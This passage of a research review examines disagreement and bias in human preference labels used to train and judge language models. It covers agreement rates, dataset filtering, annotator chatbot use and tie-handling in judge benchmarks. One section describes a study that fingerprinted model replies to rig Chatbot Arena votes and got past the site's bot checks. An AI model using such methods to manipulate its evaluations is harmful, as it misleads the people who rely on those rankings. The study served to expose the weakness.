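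Reply pairs in HH-RLHF were harder to compare because related models wrote both replies. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of paired replies with a program that converts texts into lists of numbers and compares them. The replies were much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. Although a single wrong number may be enough to make one of two similarly worded replies worse, similar replies give annotators fewer differences to judge by. This could explain some of the gap in agreement between HH-RLHF and other collections.

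Rankings also make agreement rates harder to compare. A contractor who ranks nine replies for InstructGPT produces 36 pairs, only eight of which are adjacent in the ranking. The other 28 include easy pairs, such as the best reply against the worst. If Ouyang and colleagues counted every pair, their 73% agreement rate includes many easy decisions, while a dataset with two similar replies per prompt would have few.

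Dsouza and Kovatchev found little evidence that some pairs are simply hard and can be set aside. Their annotators compared the replies in each pair directly and also rated each reply separately on a scale of 1 to 5. The pairs that divided people in the direct comparison were mostly not the ones with disputed ratings, and the correlation between the two kinds of disagreement was only 0.2.

Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label the same set of replies in two ways. The crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Agreement between the crowdworkers and the researchers rose too.

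A likely explanation is that an overall preference combines two judgments. Suppose one reply explains clearly how to mix two cleaning products, and the other is less informative but warns about toxic fumes. Two people might agree on which reply is more informative and which is safer, yet prefer different replies because they weigh safety differently. HH-RLHF's workers and OpenAssistant's rankers had to give a single answer to a question with several parts. They would probably have agreed more often if the researchers had asked about each part separately.

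### Discussion and filtering

All the rates in the first table describe people who judged on their own. For *DeepResearch RewardBench*, a benchmark of long research reports written by AI systems, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three PhD-level annotators independently rank the reports on each research task. The annotators then discussed any differences and tried to settle on one ranking, and the researchers discarded the item if they couldn't. Agreement was 63% before the discussions and about 85% after.

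If both figures use the same measure, the discussions resolved about three-fifths of the disagreement. Some of that disagreement was probably error, since most of the reports are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and one reader could easily miss a flaw that another had noticed. But people can also give way to a confident colleague, and an agreement rate doesn't show whether they did that or corrected a mistake. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) cites an older case, the summarisation project, where the agreement rate was 95% after discussion.

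The initial 63% for the research reports is hard to compare with the 63% for HH-RLHF because Liu and colleagues do not define their measure of agreement, and their benchmark includes sets of two, three and four reports. Two people ranking two reports at random would agree half the time, but with four reports they would produce the same order only once in 24 tries. The reports in each set were also unusually well matched, since Liu and colleagues kept only sets whose lengths differed by no more than 10% and whose quality scores were fairly close.

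HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, shows how far filtering can raise agreement. Instead of choosing a winner, its annotators rated each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. A difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one. For helpfulness, kappa rose in two steps:

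| Stage | Kappa for helpfulness |
|---|---:|
| Initial collection | 0.465 |
| After improvements to the process | 0.706 |
| After removing disputed items | 0.791 |

Some of the first increase may reflect better labelling. Wang and colleagues clarified their guidelines, for example on how to judge helpfulness when the request was unclear. However, they also kept only the three ratings closest together. For example, if three annotators give a reply 0, 3 and 4, the ratings are more than two points apart, so two more people rate it. If they give it 1 and 3, the three closest ratings are 3, 3 and 4. A reply that one person considered worthless then goes into the dataset as a good reply with almost no disagreement.

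The vendor also removed the ratings of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The second increase came after Wang and colleagues dropped every item on which the remaining helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, about 10% of the total. Overall, about half of all annotations were left out of the dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences could have come from individual preferences rather than misunderstandings. The final kappa of 0.791 describes only the ratings that were kept, and two annotators rating a new reply would probably agree less.

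Dsouza and Kovatchev's data show that filtering can raise measured agreement without changing any labels. They combined each annotator's choice and its strength into a score from −2 (the first reply is much better) to +2 (the second is much better). On 13% of the pairs, the two annotators' scores were at least three points apart. Removing those pairs raised kappa for the scores from 0.43 to 0.72 and strict agreement on the winner from 59% to 67%.

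Kappa can also be low because one answer is very common, as when Ana and Ben usually picked the stronger chatbot. This may be why kappa for coherence was only 0.428 even in HelpSteer2's final data, where the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

If someone would choose a different reply next week, we can hardly expect a second person to match the first choice. The best test would be to ask people the same question about the same pairs after a delay, with the pairs in a new order. Dsouza and Kovatchev came close. Each annotator compared the replies in 40 pairs and, at a separate time, rated the same 80 replies one by one. The researchers reshuffled the items between the two tasks.

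To compare the results, Dsouza and Kovatchev treated the higher-rated reply as the annotator's choice and equal ratings as no preference. The same person's two answers matched in 60% of cases, barely more than the 59% for two different people. Ties distort this comparison again, because someone who slightly prefers one reply may still give both a 4. The similar figures therefore don't establish that people agree with strangers about as often as with themselves.

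Outright reversals are more informative. In 12% of cases, an annotator preferred one reply in the comparison but rated the other higher. Two different annotators chose opposite replies in 19% of cases. When an annotator favored a reply in both the comparison and the ratings, it was the same reply 77% to 83% of the time, depending on how many ties occurred in both. When two different annotators each picked a winner, they agreed about 72% of the time.

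A good part of the disagreement between these students could therefore come from individual students being inconsistent, and they had no obvious reason to be less consistent than paid crowdworkers or volunteers. But rating and comparing are different tasks, and Dsouza and Kovatchev suspect that they measure somewhat different things, because a direct comparison may draw attention to a difference that nobody would notice when rating each reply alone. The 12% is probably higher than the share of choices the students would have reversed if they had made the same comparison twice.

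## Why do annotators choose differently, and which errors do they share?

Suppose one of two replies is clearly better and each annotator, working alone, picks it 70% of the time. Two annotators choose the same winner only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a majority vote of three picks the better reply 78% of the time. Now suppose the worse reply contains a confidently stated falsehood that leads 90% of annotators to choose it. Two annotators agree 82% of the time, about as often as MT-Bench's labelers, but a majority vote of three picks the worse reply 97% of the time.

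When annotators make scattered mistakes, they agree less often, but collecting more votes tends to cancel the mistakes out. More votes reinforce the errors that annotators share, which also raise agreement. Some scattered differences come from taste rather than error, and in those cases more votes only show which taste is more common.

### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of disagreement between annotators. The researchers obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had been published with only merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, counting the disputed ones that Nvidia removed, and the researchers inferred each annotator's choice from the ratings.

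In 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, annotators preferred different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

The researchers read samples of these pairs and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

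| Cause of disagreement | Example of a prompt | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Length | Is a gold or silver necklace a better gift? | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Compare two regional styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
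| Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| What the model can do | A sum with odd spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Find a generator of a group in modular arithmetic | 14% | 24% |

For the first prompt, one reply described the virtues of PostgreSQL, a database program, in the first person, while the other showed a database command line ready for input. Both are reasonable readings of a vague request. The replies about necklaces differed mainly in length, at 356 and 53 words. On hot pot, one reply went through the differences feature by feature, and the other gave each city its own heading.

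People disagree about what an assistant should be willing to say in response to the pet question. One reply rejected physical discipline, and the other listed supposedly acceptable methods. Such disputes were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, and nearly absent from HelpSteer2. Their frequency therefore depends heavily on a dataset's prompts.

Only the last row clearly involves mistakes. In the example, one reply recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers but doesn't solve the problem. An annotator who didn't know the mathematics could easily have accepted that reply.

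Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreements were not errors. The evidence is stronger for the first claim than for the second. The researchers inferred the causes from the replies, and when three of them independently labelled the same new pairs, their kappa was only about 0.6. Someone who chose the 53-word reply about necklaces may have liked its brevity, or may not have read the longer one.

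### Careless, hostile and arbitrary votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena get free access to chatbots whether or not they vote carefully. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes three kinds of problem votes. Apathetic votes come from people who click without thinking, and adversarial votes come from people who want to promote a particular model. Arbitrary votes are sincere, but they concern questions on which neither reply is clearly better.

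To study apathy, Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some with random votes, and recalculated the ranking to see how three of the models moved. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th place, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, which made their positions easier to change. The simulation treats the original votes as accurate, although some of them must have been careless. Nobody knows how many, and Zhao and colleagues give no estimate.

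Adversarial voters have to identify which model wrote a reply, because the site hides the models' names. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that does this if the attacker has access to the model. It checks how often the tokens in a reply are among those to which the model assigns a high probability. The program recognised at least 91% of the replies written by each of the three models, and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other replies to them. When adversarial voters cast 10% of the votes to promote a chosen model, Mistral-7b-instruct rose from 36th to 29th and Llama-2-7b-chat from 21st to 17th.

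In October 2024, the researchers also tested the live site's bot checks and got past them with a program that sent 100 prompts. They voted only for ties, to avoid distorting the results.

To study arbitrary votes, the researchers recruited four computer science students who were keen to do the job well. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers questions. They judged replies to broad questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Across four pairings of models, Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, with an average of about 0.06. The large gap in strength between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o may have lowered kappa for that pairing, but kappa was also close to zero for better-matched models.

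These results show that we can't identify careless voters by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. If thoughtful people split evenly on a question, someone who clicks at random will match them as often as they match each other. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing voters' overall rankings of the models instead, since people who differ on single questions tend to agree more about which models are better.

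### Confidence hides factual errors

Careless votes scatter in all directions. A persuasive style can push careful and careless annotators the same way.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by changing the tone of models' replies. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond normally, to sound authoritative and persuasive, or to sound cautious and unsure. Two further versions of the instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers on Prolific then marked the errors in each reply, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures exclude replies in which the model refused to answer.

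| Tone | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers considered the cautious replies the least accurate and the confident ones the most accurate, but the researchers found the reverse. With only about 60 replies for each version, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for that. The researchers knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their marks. They also noticed that cautious replies tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

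The crowdworkers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of replies, and median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour. If that rate applied here, a typical worker spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two replies, and checking even one doubtful claim could have taken all of that time.

Mistakes also seem to have little effect on how people rate a reply. In an earlier experiment with 900 replies, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and another rate overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. People may not mind errors much, or the quality raters may not have noticed the errors that the other group marked.

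A fault in one quality can also lower a reply's ratings on another. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers a reply that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these replies as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, although an off-topic reply can be true.

Replies that sounded more assertive tended to receive higher ratings for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because better replies may sound more confident.

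### Length and formatting

Annotators tend to favor longer replies, but length also causes them to disagree. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality ratings rose with length until replies became repetitive. Length was the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

These findings are compatible. If 65% of annotators favour the longer of two replies, two annotators will disagree 46% of the time, which looks like a matter of personal taste. But a majority vote of three will choose the longer reply 72% of the time, so merging the votes strengthens a mild preference that many annotators don't share.

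A longer reply may contain more useful information, so preferring it isn't always an error. Whether it is one also depends on the annotators' instructions. OpenAssistant's rankers had to ignore length unless a reply was padded, so choosing a reply merely because it was longer would have been a label error. The same choice would not have been an error in HH-RLHF, whose workers could decide for themselves what counted as helpful.

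There is less evidence on formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about when lists and headings are appropriate, but their figures don't show which style most people prefer.

### Agreeing with the user

Annotators might also reward replies that tell users what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They selected conversations in which the user made a claim, and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview rate each reply on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. In the third dataset, Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies, and the researchers split these replies into pairs.

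| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (more minus less) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When the two replies differed in agreeableness, people in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. This preference is modest and partly justified, because the better reply will usually agree with a user who is right, for example that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

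Favouring replies that agree with the user is a problem when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, annotators favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured replies that pushed back, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the annotators' role explain part of the difference. Arena visitors judge replies to their own prompts, and may find it harder to reward a reply that criticises them than one that criticises a stranger.

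The study doesn't separate agreeableness from other qualities, so people may have chosen agreeable replies because those replies were longer or more detailed. Still, Chatbot Arena's votes on mistaken moral claims may reflect a shared error, and Community Alignment's results suggest that collecting the labels differently could avoid it.

### When annotators ask a chatbot

Annotators who use the same chatbot tend to give the same answers. Most estimates of how often annotators use chatbots come from writing tasks and surveys. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on MTurk had used a language model to summarise a text. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at around 30% for a summarisation task. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder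 to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced use by about half.

Later results vary widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two of them and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. The samples are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

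A much larger study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), supports the lower figure for Prolific. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users to their 712,930 submissions on the platform and found that AI assistance was rare and highly concentrated. Researchers routinely approved the AI-assisted submissions. The histories cover only ChatGPT, and people who donate their histories may be unusually honest.

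None of these studies measured chatbot use in preference labelling. Annotators have less to gain from using a chatbot there, because clicking on a reply takes less effort than writing a summary. But reading two long replies carefully is slow, and an annotator can paste both into a chatbot in seconds.

Annotators' use of chatbots to choose labels would also be hard to catch. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed chatbot use. Their most common clues were an AI-like writing style, which a preference label can't show, and unusually fast work.

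Agreement rates would hardly reveal the problem either. If people were evenly split on every pair, but 20% of annotators submitted the same chatbot's choice instead of their own, that choice would get 60% of the votes on average. Agreement between two annotators would rise only from 50% to 52%, but a majority vote of three would match the chatbot 65% of the time.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical test for detecting workers who copy a chatbot's answers. The organiser asks a chatbot the same questions, groups the questions by its answer, and checks whether a worker still agrees with other workers within each group more often than chance would produce. Honest workers should, because they notice things the chatbot misses, while someone who only copies the chatbot should not. The test worked well on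 simulated cheats, but it would be less effective at detecting a worker who forms an opinion and then defers to a chatbot.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) show that people easily adopt a model's answers even when they are not cheating. They had 410 crowdworkers sort quotations from community discussions by theme, with or without suggestions from a language model. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the overall pattern of labels changed significantly. An annotator who consults a chatbot about two replies is in a similar position, although the experiment did not involve preference labelling.

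Age protects some datasets. Anthropic published HH-RLHF before ChatGPT existed, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers worked in the months after its release.

### Is disagreement information?

Many researchers object to treating the minority's labels as noise. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty did so in their 2015 article "Truth Is a Lie". According to *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), Aroyo and Welty hold that disagreement can reflect meaningful differences in interpretation, so it doesn't show that the annotation failed. In 2022, Barbara Plank gave this disagreement a neutral name, "human label variation". Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve these differences.

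One reason to think that disagreement isn't just occasional error is that many disagreements persist no matter how many people are asked. Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe an earlier project that collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 logical inference items. Annotators remained divided on most items, whereas their votes should have converged if each item had one right answer and they only slipped now and then.

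Another argument is that disagreement identifies unclear questions. If annotators split over the PostgreSQL prompt, the model should perhaps ask what the user wants, but a developer who sees only the winning answer can't learn this.

Some labels are wrong. Weber-Genzel and colleagues accept that people can validly choose different labels, but note that annotators also misunderstand instructions and click on the wrong option. Their 500 items had 878 labels, counting each different label once per item, and for 129 of these, nobody who had chosen the label still defended it later. Removing every answer that its own annotator had rejected raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, so mistakes caused a substantial part of the disagreement, but a large part remained without them. Errors also appeared in 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Treating such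 errors as valid perspectives doesn't help users, for example when an answer about group theory brings in the Sieve of Eratosthenes.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or slips, and as signal if people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The distinction is sensible, but preference labels often involve both. Two annotators may disagree about a long reply because one likes detail and also missed an error that the other caught.

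*Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes systematic from random variation in annotators' choices, because a model can learn to predict only the systematic kind. But a systematic pattern isn't necessarily legitimate, since annotators also systematically trust false claims that are stated confidently.

Both sides have a reason to keep the individual votes, because when most annotators share an error, the few dissenters are right.

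### Telling mistakes from tastes

Suppose an annotator prefers the fluent election reply with the wrong numbers to the one that admits ignorance. At least four explanations are possible, and different tests would help to separate them. The likely results are:

| Explanation | Judging the pair again | Giving a reason | Seeing a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked without reading | May well switch | Vague or unrelated to the replies | Could go either way |
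| Missed the wrong numbers | Same choice | Praises the reply's accuracy | Withdraws the choice |
| Noticed them but wanted an outline | Same choice | Mentions the errors | Keeps the choice |
| Copied a chatbot | Same choice if the chatbot repeats it | Fluent, but borrowed | Could go either way |

Re-annotation is best at exposing passing slips. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, explain why with a formula for the label that a person gives an item on a particular occasion:

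label = f(μ + δ, β, ρ, σ)

Here μ is the interpretation that people share, δ is this person's own stable departure from it, and β is the difficulty of the item. ρ is the person's general habits, such as being strict or careless, and σ is temporary influences such as tiredness. If the same person labels the same item twice, only σ should change, so any difference between the labels should come from σ. Having several people label the same items helps to separate difficult items from unusual annotators. Finding δ requires both kinds of repetition, and few datasets have either.

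A second judgment can't expose a shared error, though, because an annotator who missed the wrong numbers once will probably miss them again, and the next annotator probably will too.

Written reasons are more informative because they can show what a person noticed, but people may not know why they chose as they did. Lin and colleagues asked nine experts to explain their criteria after scoring business proposals, then used the explanations to adjust a language model to imitate each expert's scores. For seven of the nine, adding the stated criteria made the imitation worse than using only the expert's professional background. The model's small size or the method of adjusting it could explain this result, but Lin and colleagues also suspect that some criteria were later rationalisations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting each reason along with the label.

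Fact-checking is the only one of these tests that doesn't rely on the annotator's own judgment, so it is the best one for catching confident falsehoods. Hosking and colleagues' comparison depended on it. But it is slow, and it doesn't help annotators choose between two accurate replies that differ in length or tone.

Consistent differences between annotators are the best evidence that their tastes differ. If Ana picks the shorter reply in 90 of 100 pairs and Ben picks the longer one just as often, they are unlikely to be clicking at random. But annotators can also be consistently wrong. Chew and colleagues give the example of a medical claim that one annotator always labels correctly and another, who lacks the training, always gets wrong.

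Chew and colleagues applied their approach to Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, in which annotators had reviewed each other's reasons. Whether a reason was accepted depended at least as much on the reviewer as on the item, and certain pairs of annotators consistently accepted each other's reasons. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence of real differences in interpretation. The evidence is weak because there were only four annotators, and Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two people may also agree because they use the same faulty shortcut.

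OpenAssistant's merged rankings don't allow this kind of analysis.

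## What is lost when the top-ranked reply is treated as the correct answer?

In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg. Reply A recommends seven minutes for a soft yolk. Reply B recommends six minutes for a soft yolk and ten for a hard one. Reply C recommends two minutes, which would leave the egg mostly raw. Two rankers rank the replies A, B, C, and the third ranks them B, A, C.

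The merged ranking is A, B, C. To turn it into an answer key, a researcher splits it into pairs and treats the higher-ranked reply in each pair as correct. This gives A over B, A over C and B over C. Some possible verdicts from a judge would then score as follows:

| Judge's verdict | Rankers who agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | 2 of 3 | Right |
| B is better than A | 1 of 3 | Wrong |
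| C is better than A | None | Wrong |
| A and B are equally good | Not an option for rankers | Depends on the benchmark |

When the top-ranked reply is treated as the correct answer, a judge is penalized as much for preferring a good reply to it as for preferring a bad one.

### What the answer key leaves out

OpenAssistant's files don't include the size of each majority, so a researcher can't give a pair decided 2 to 1 less weight than a unanimous one. A 2-to-1 vote is weak evidence of what other people would choose. If 55% of all users preferred A, a majority of three randomly chosen rankers would prefer B about 43% of the time.

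Even a unanimous vote may reflect only a slight preference. All three rankers might slightly prefer A because it is shorter, but think B would serve the user just as well. They couldn't record a near-tie because they had to put the replies in order. If a benchmark then asks a judge to pick the best of the three replies, a judge that picks B gets no credit. And when the majority preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), the answer key must put at least one pair in the opposite order from the one most rankers preferred.

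Rank 0 also means only that a reply was the best available. If A had recommended one minute and B forty, a judge that gave all three replies 1 out of 5 would score them accurately but fail to identify the "correct" one. RewardBench 2 avoids this problem by comparing one correct reply with three incorrect ones.

### A judge trained and tested on OpenAssistant

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used OpenAssistant's ranks both as training data and as an answer key. They wanted a language model to improve by grading its own replies. Their model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, first needed some human examples. It then went through repeated rounds of writing several replies to a prompt, scoring each out of 5, and training on the resulting preferences.

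Yuan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions using 3,200 English replies with rank 0, the top rank, which they treated as high-quality. Some were probably excellent, but others had only been ranked above worse replies.

To teach a language model to judge replies, researchers had an early version of it write a short justification and a score for each of several ranked replies. They kept these examples only if the order of the scores agreed with the ranking by OpenAssistant's volunteers, which left 1,630 examples. This removed the model's mistakes, but also cases in which the model was right and the volunteers were wrong. The judge therefore learned only from examples that agreed with OpenAssistant's rankings, and the researchers tested it on more of those rankings.

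The test set had 541 examples, with an average of 2.85 ranked replies per prompt. Each training example is a single reply with its score. If the same is true of test examples, the test set covers only about 190 prompts (541/2.85), which is also the number in a follow-up study.

Yuan and colleagues reported pairwise accuracy and four other measures. "5-best" is how often a reply the judge scored 5 out of 5 was also the one the volunteers ranked first. Exact match is the share of prompts for which the judge reproduced the volunteers' whole ranking. Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau both measure how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

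| Measure | Before judge training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| 5-best | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Exact match | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

The pairwise accuracy is impressive, especially since people who judged OpenAssistant's replies again in Barcelona matched its labels only 58% of the time. The other results are much weaker. With 2.85 replies per prompt, a reply picked at random has the top rank 35% of the time (1/2.85), so the 5-best figure of 43.2% is only 8 points above chance. The figure is low partly because it compares an absolute score with a relative rank. If a judge rightly gives full marks to two excellent replies to the same prompt, at least one of those scores counts as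 an error.

### The accuracy and the correlation do not fit together

In its simplest form, Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If a judge never ties, a pairwise accuracy of 81.7% means 18.3% of the pairs are in the wrong order, so tau should be 0.817 − 0.183 = 0.634. The reported value is 0.324, about half of that.

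The trained judge's exact-match rate, 14.3%, is also strangely low. Two replies have two possible orders and three have six, so a judge that ordered replies at random, without ties, would reproduce the whole ranking for at least 22% of prompts, given this average number of replies per prompt.

Tied scores are the likely cause. The judge gave whole points out of 5, and Yuan and colleagues noticed while preparing the training data that many replies got a 4. A single tie makes an exact match impossible, because the volunteers' ranking has no ties. The effect of a tie on pairwise accuracy depends on how the researchers counted it, which they do not state.

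A second result bears on these possibilities. Before settling on their scoring instructions, Yuan and colleagues tried a version that described five grades and asked the model to choose one. With that version, the model's pairwise accuracy before judge training was 26.6%, well below a coin flip, and its tau was −0.16.

The table below shows which ways of counting ties could produce each pair of numbers. It also shows how much the choice matters for an invented judge that orders 41 of 100 pairs correctly, orders 9 incorrectly and rates the other 50 as ties. Its tau is 0.32, close to the reported value.

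| A tie counts as | Invented judge's accuracy | Could give 81.7% and tau 0.324 | Could give 26.6% and tau −0.16 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Wrong | 41% | No | Yes |
| Half right | 66% | No | No |
| Right | 91% | Yes | No |
| Nothing (pair left out) | 82% | Yes | Yes |

The only explanation that fits both results is that the tied pairs were left out. In that case, the trained judge chose one reply over the other in only about half of the pairs, and it agreed with the volunteers on 81.7% of those.

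This inference assumes that Yuan and colleagues counted ties the same way both times, and it treats all the pairs as one pool. They may instead have calculated tau for each prompt and averaged the results, which would change the numbers somewhat, though probably not by half.

If the inference is right, much of the judge's improvement comes from the scoring. Pairwise accuracy rose by 13.6 points in the first round, while tau rose only from 0.233 to 0.253. With half credit for ties, accuracy would have risen from about 62% before judge training to 66% after the third round, instead of from 65.1% to 81.7%.

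Ties don't fully explain the 26.6%, because a negative tau means the model put more pairs in the wrong order than in the right order. Yuan and colleagues think the model struggled to treat scoring as a multiple-choice problem. That could explain random guessing, but guessing would put tau near zero.

The follow-up study, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), supports the explanation based on ties. It tested a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 190 OpenAssistant prompts with 580 ranked replies. The best version of the judge agreed with the volunteers 66.6% of the time when ties got half credit and 68.3% when ties were left out. Another version had a Spearman correlation of 0.347, almost the same as the 0.349 in the earlier study, but its agreement was only 64.1% with half credit for ties and 67.2% without ties.

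The follow-up averaged 11 scores for each reply, which breaks many ties because an average can fall between whole points. The best judge tied on about 9% of pairs, estimated from the gap between the two rates. Another version tied on about 35%, and leaving those pairs out raised its agreement from 57.7% to 62.0%. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists the five-point scale among the study's weaknesses because it "often results in ties".

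### How ties can reward a vague judge

Machine translation researchers had already encountered this problem. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared the grades that programs gave translations with those given by human experts. Older programs produced finely graded scores and gave both translations in a pair the same score at most 1.3% of the time. A program that asked GPT-4 for a grade produced ties on 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages.

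Researchers showed that coarser scores can make a program that scores translations look better. They sorted one program's finely graded scores into a few equal ranges, so that similar translations got the same grade. This discarded information, yet the program's measured correlation with the experts rose by a large margin. When all the translations of a sentence had the same grade, the correlation for that sentence was undefined and dropped out of the average, and the sentences that dropped out tended to be the difficult ones.

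Ignoring ties can also give a less accurate program the higher score. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, people give four translations the same grade and two others different grades. One program reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the other two translations, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second program puts all six in a strict order and gets the six tied pairs wrong. Three versions of Kendall's tau that a major translation workshop had used ignored pairs that people had graded equally, so they gave the second program a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78.

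Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a tie as correct when people also tied, which gives the first program 93% and the second 60%. This requires human labels that include ties, and OpenAssistant's merged rankings have none, so a judge that correctly rates two replies as equally good can't earn a point for it.

The effect of leaving out ties depends on how common they are and which pairs they affect. *SESSE* (2026) presents a judging method that splits each comparison into smaller parts and counts the votes, and it reports the method's accuracy only where the votes are not tied. On RewardBench, an ordinary judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 94.5% of the untied pairs but only 69.5% of the tied ones, so leaving out ties removed harder items. But ties made up only 3.5% of the total, and removing them raised the ordinary judge's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Ties mattered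 much more in *MindTailor* (2026), which had judges compare replies meant to give emotional support. Pairs of judges agreed on 66% to 76% of items when a tie was a possible answer, and on 82% to 91% when ties were left out.

### How later studies use the rankings

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) built the chat section of *MM-Eval*, a test of judges in 18 languages, from 444 pairs of OpenAssistant replies in seven languages. They selected samples they considered high-quality from OpenAssistant's validation set and treated the higher-ranked reply in each pair as correct.

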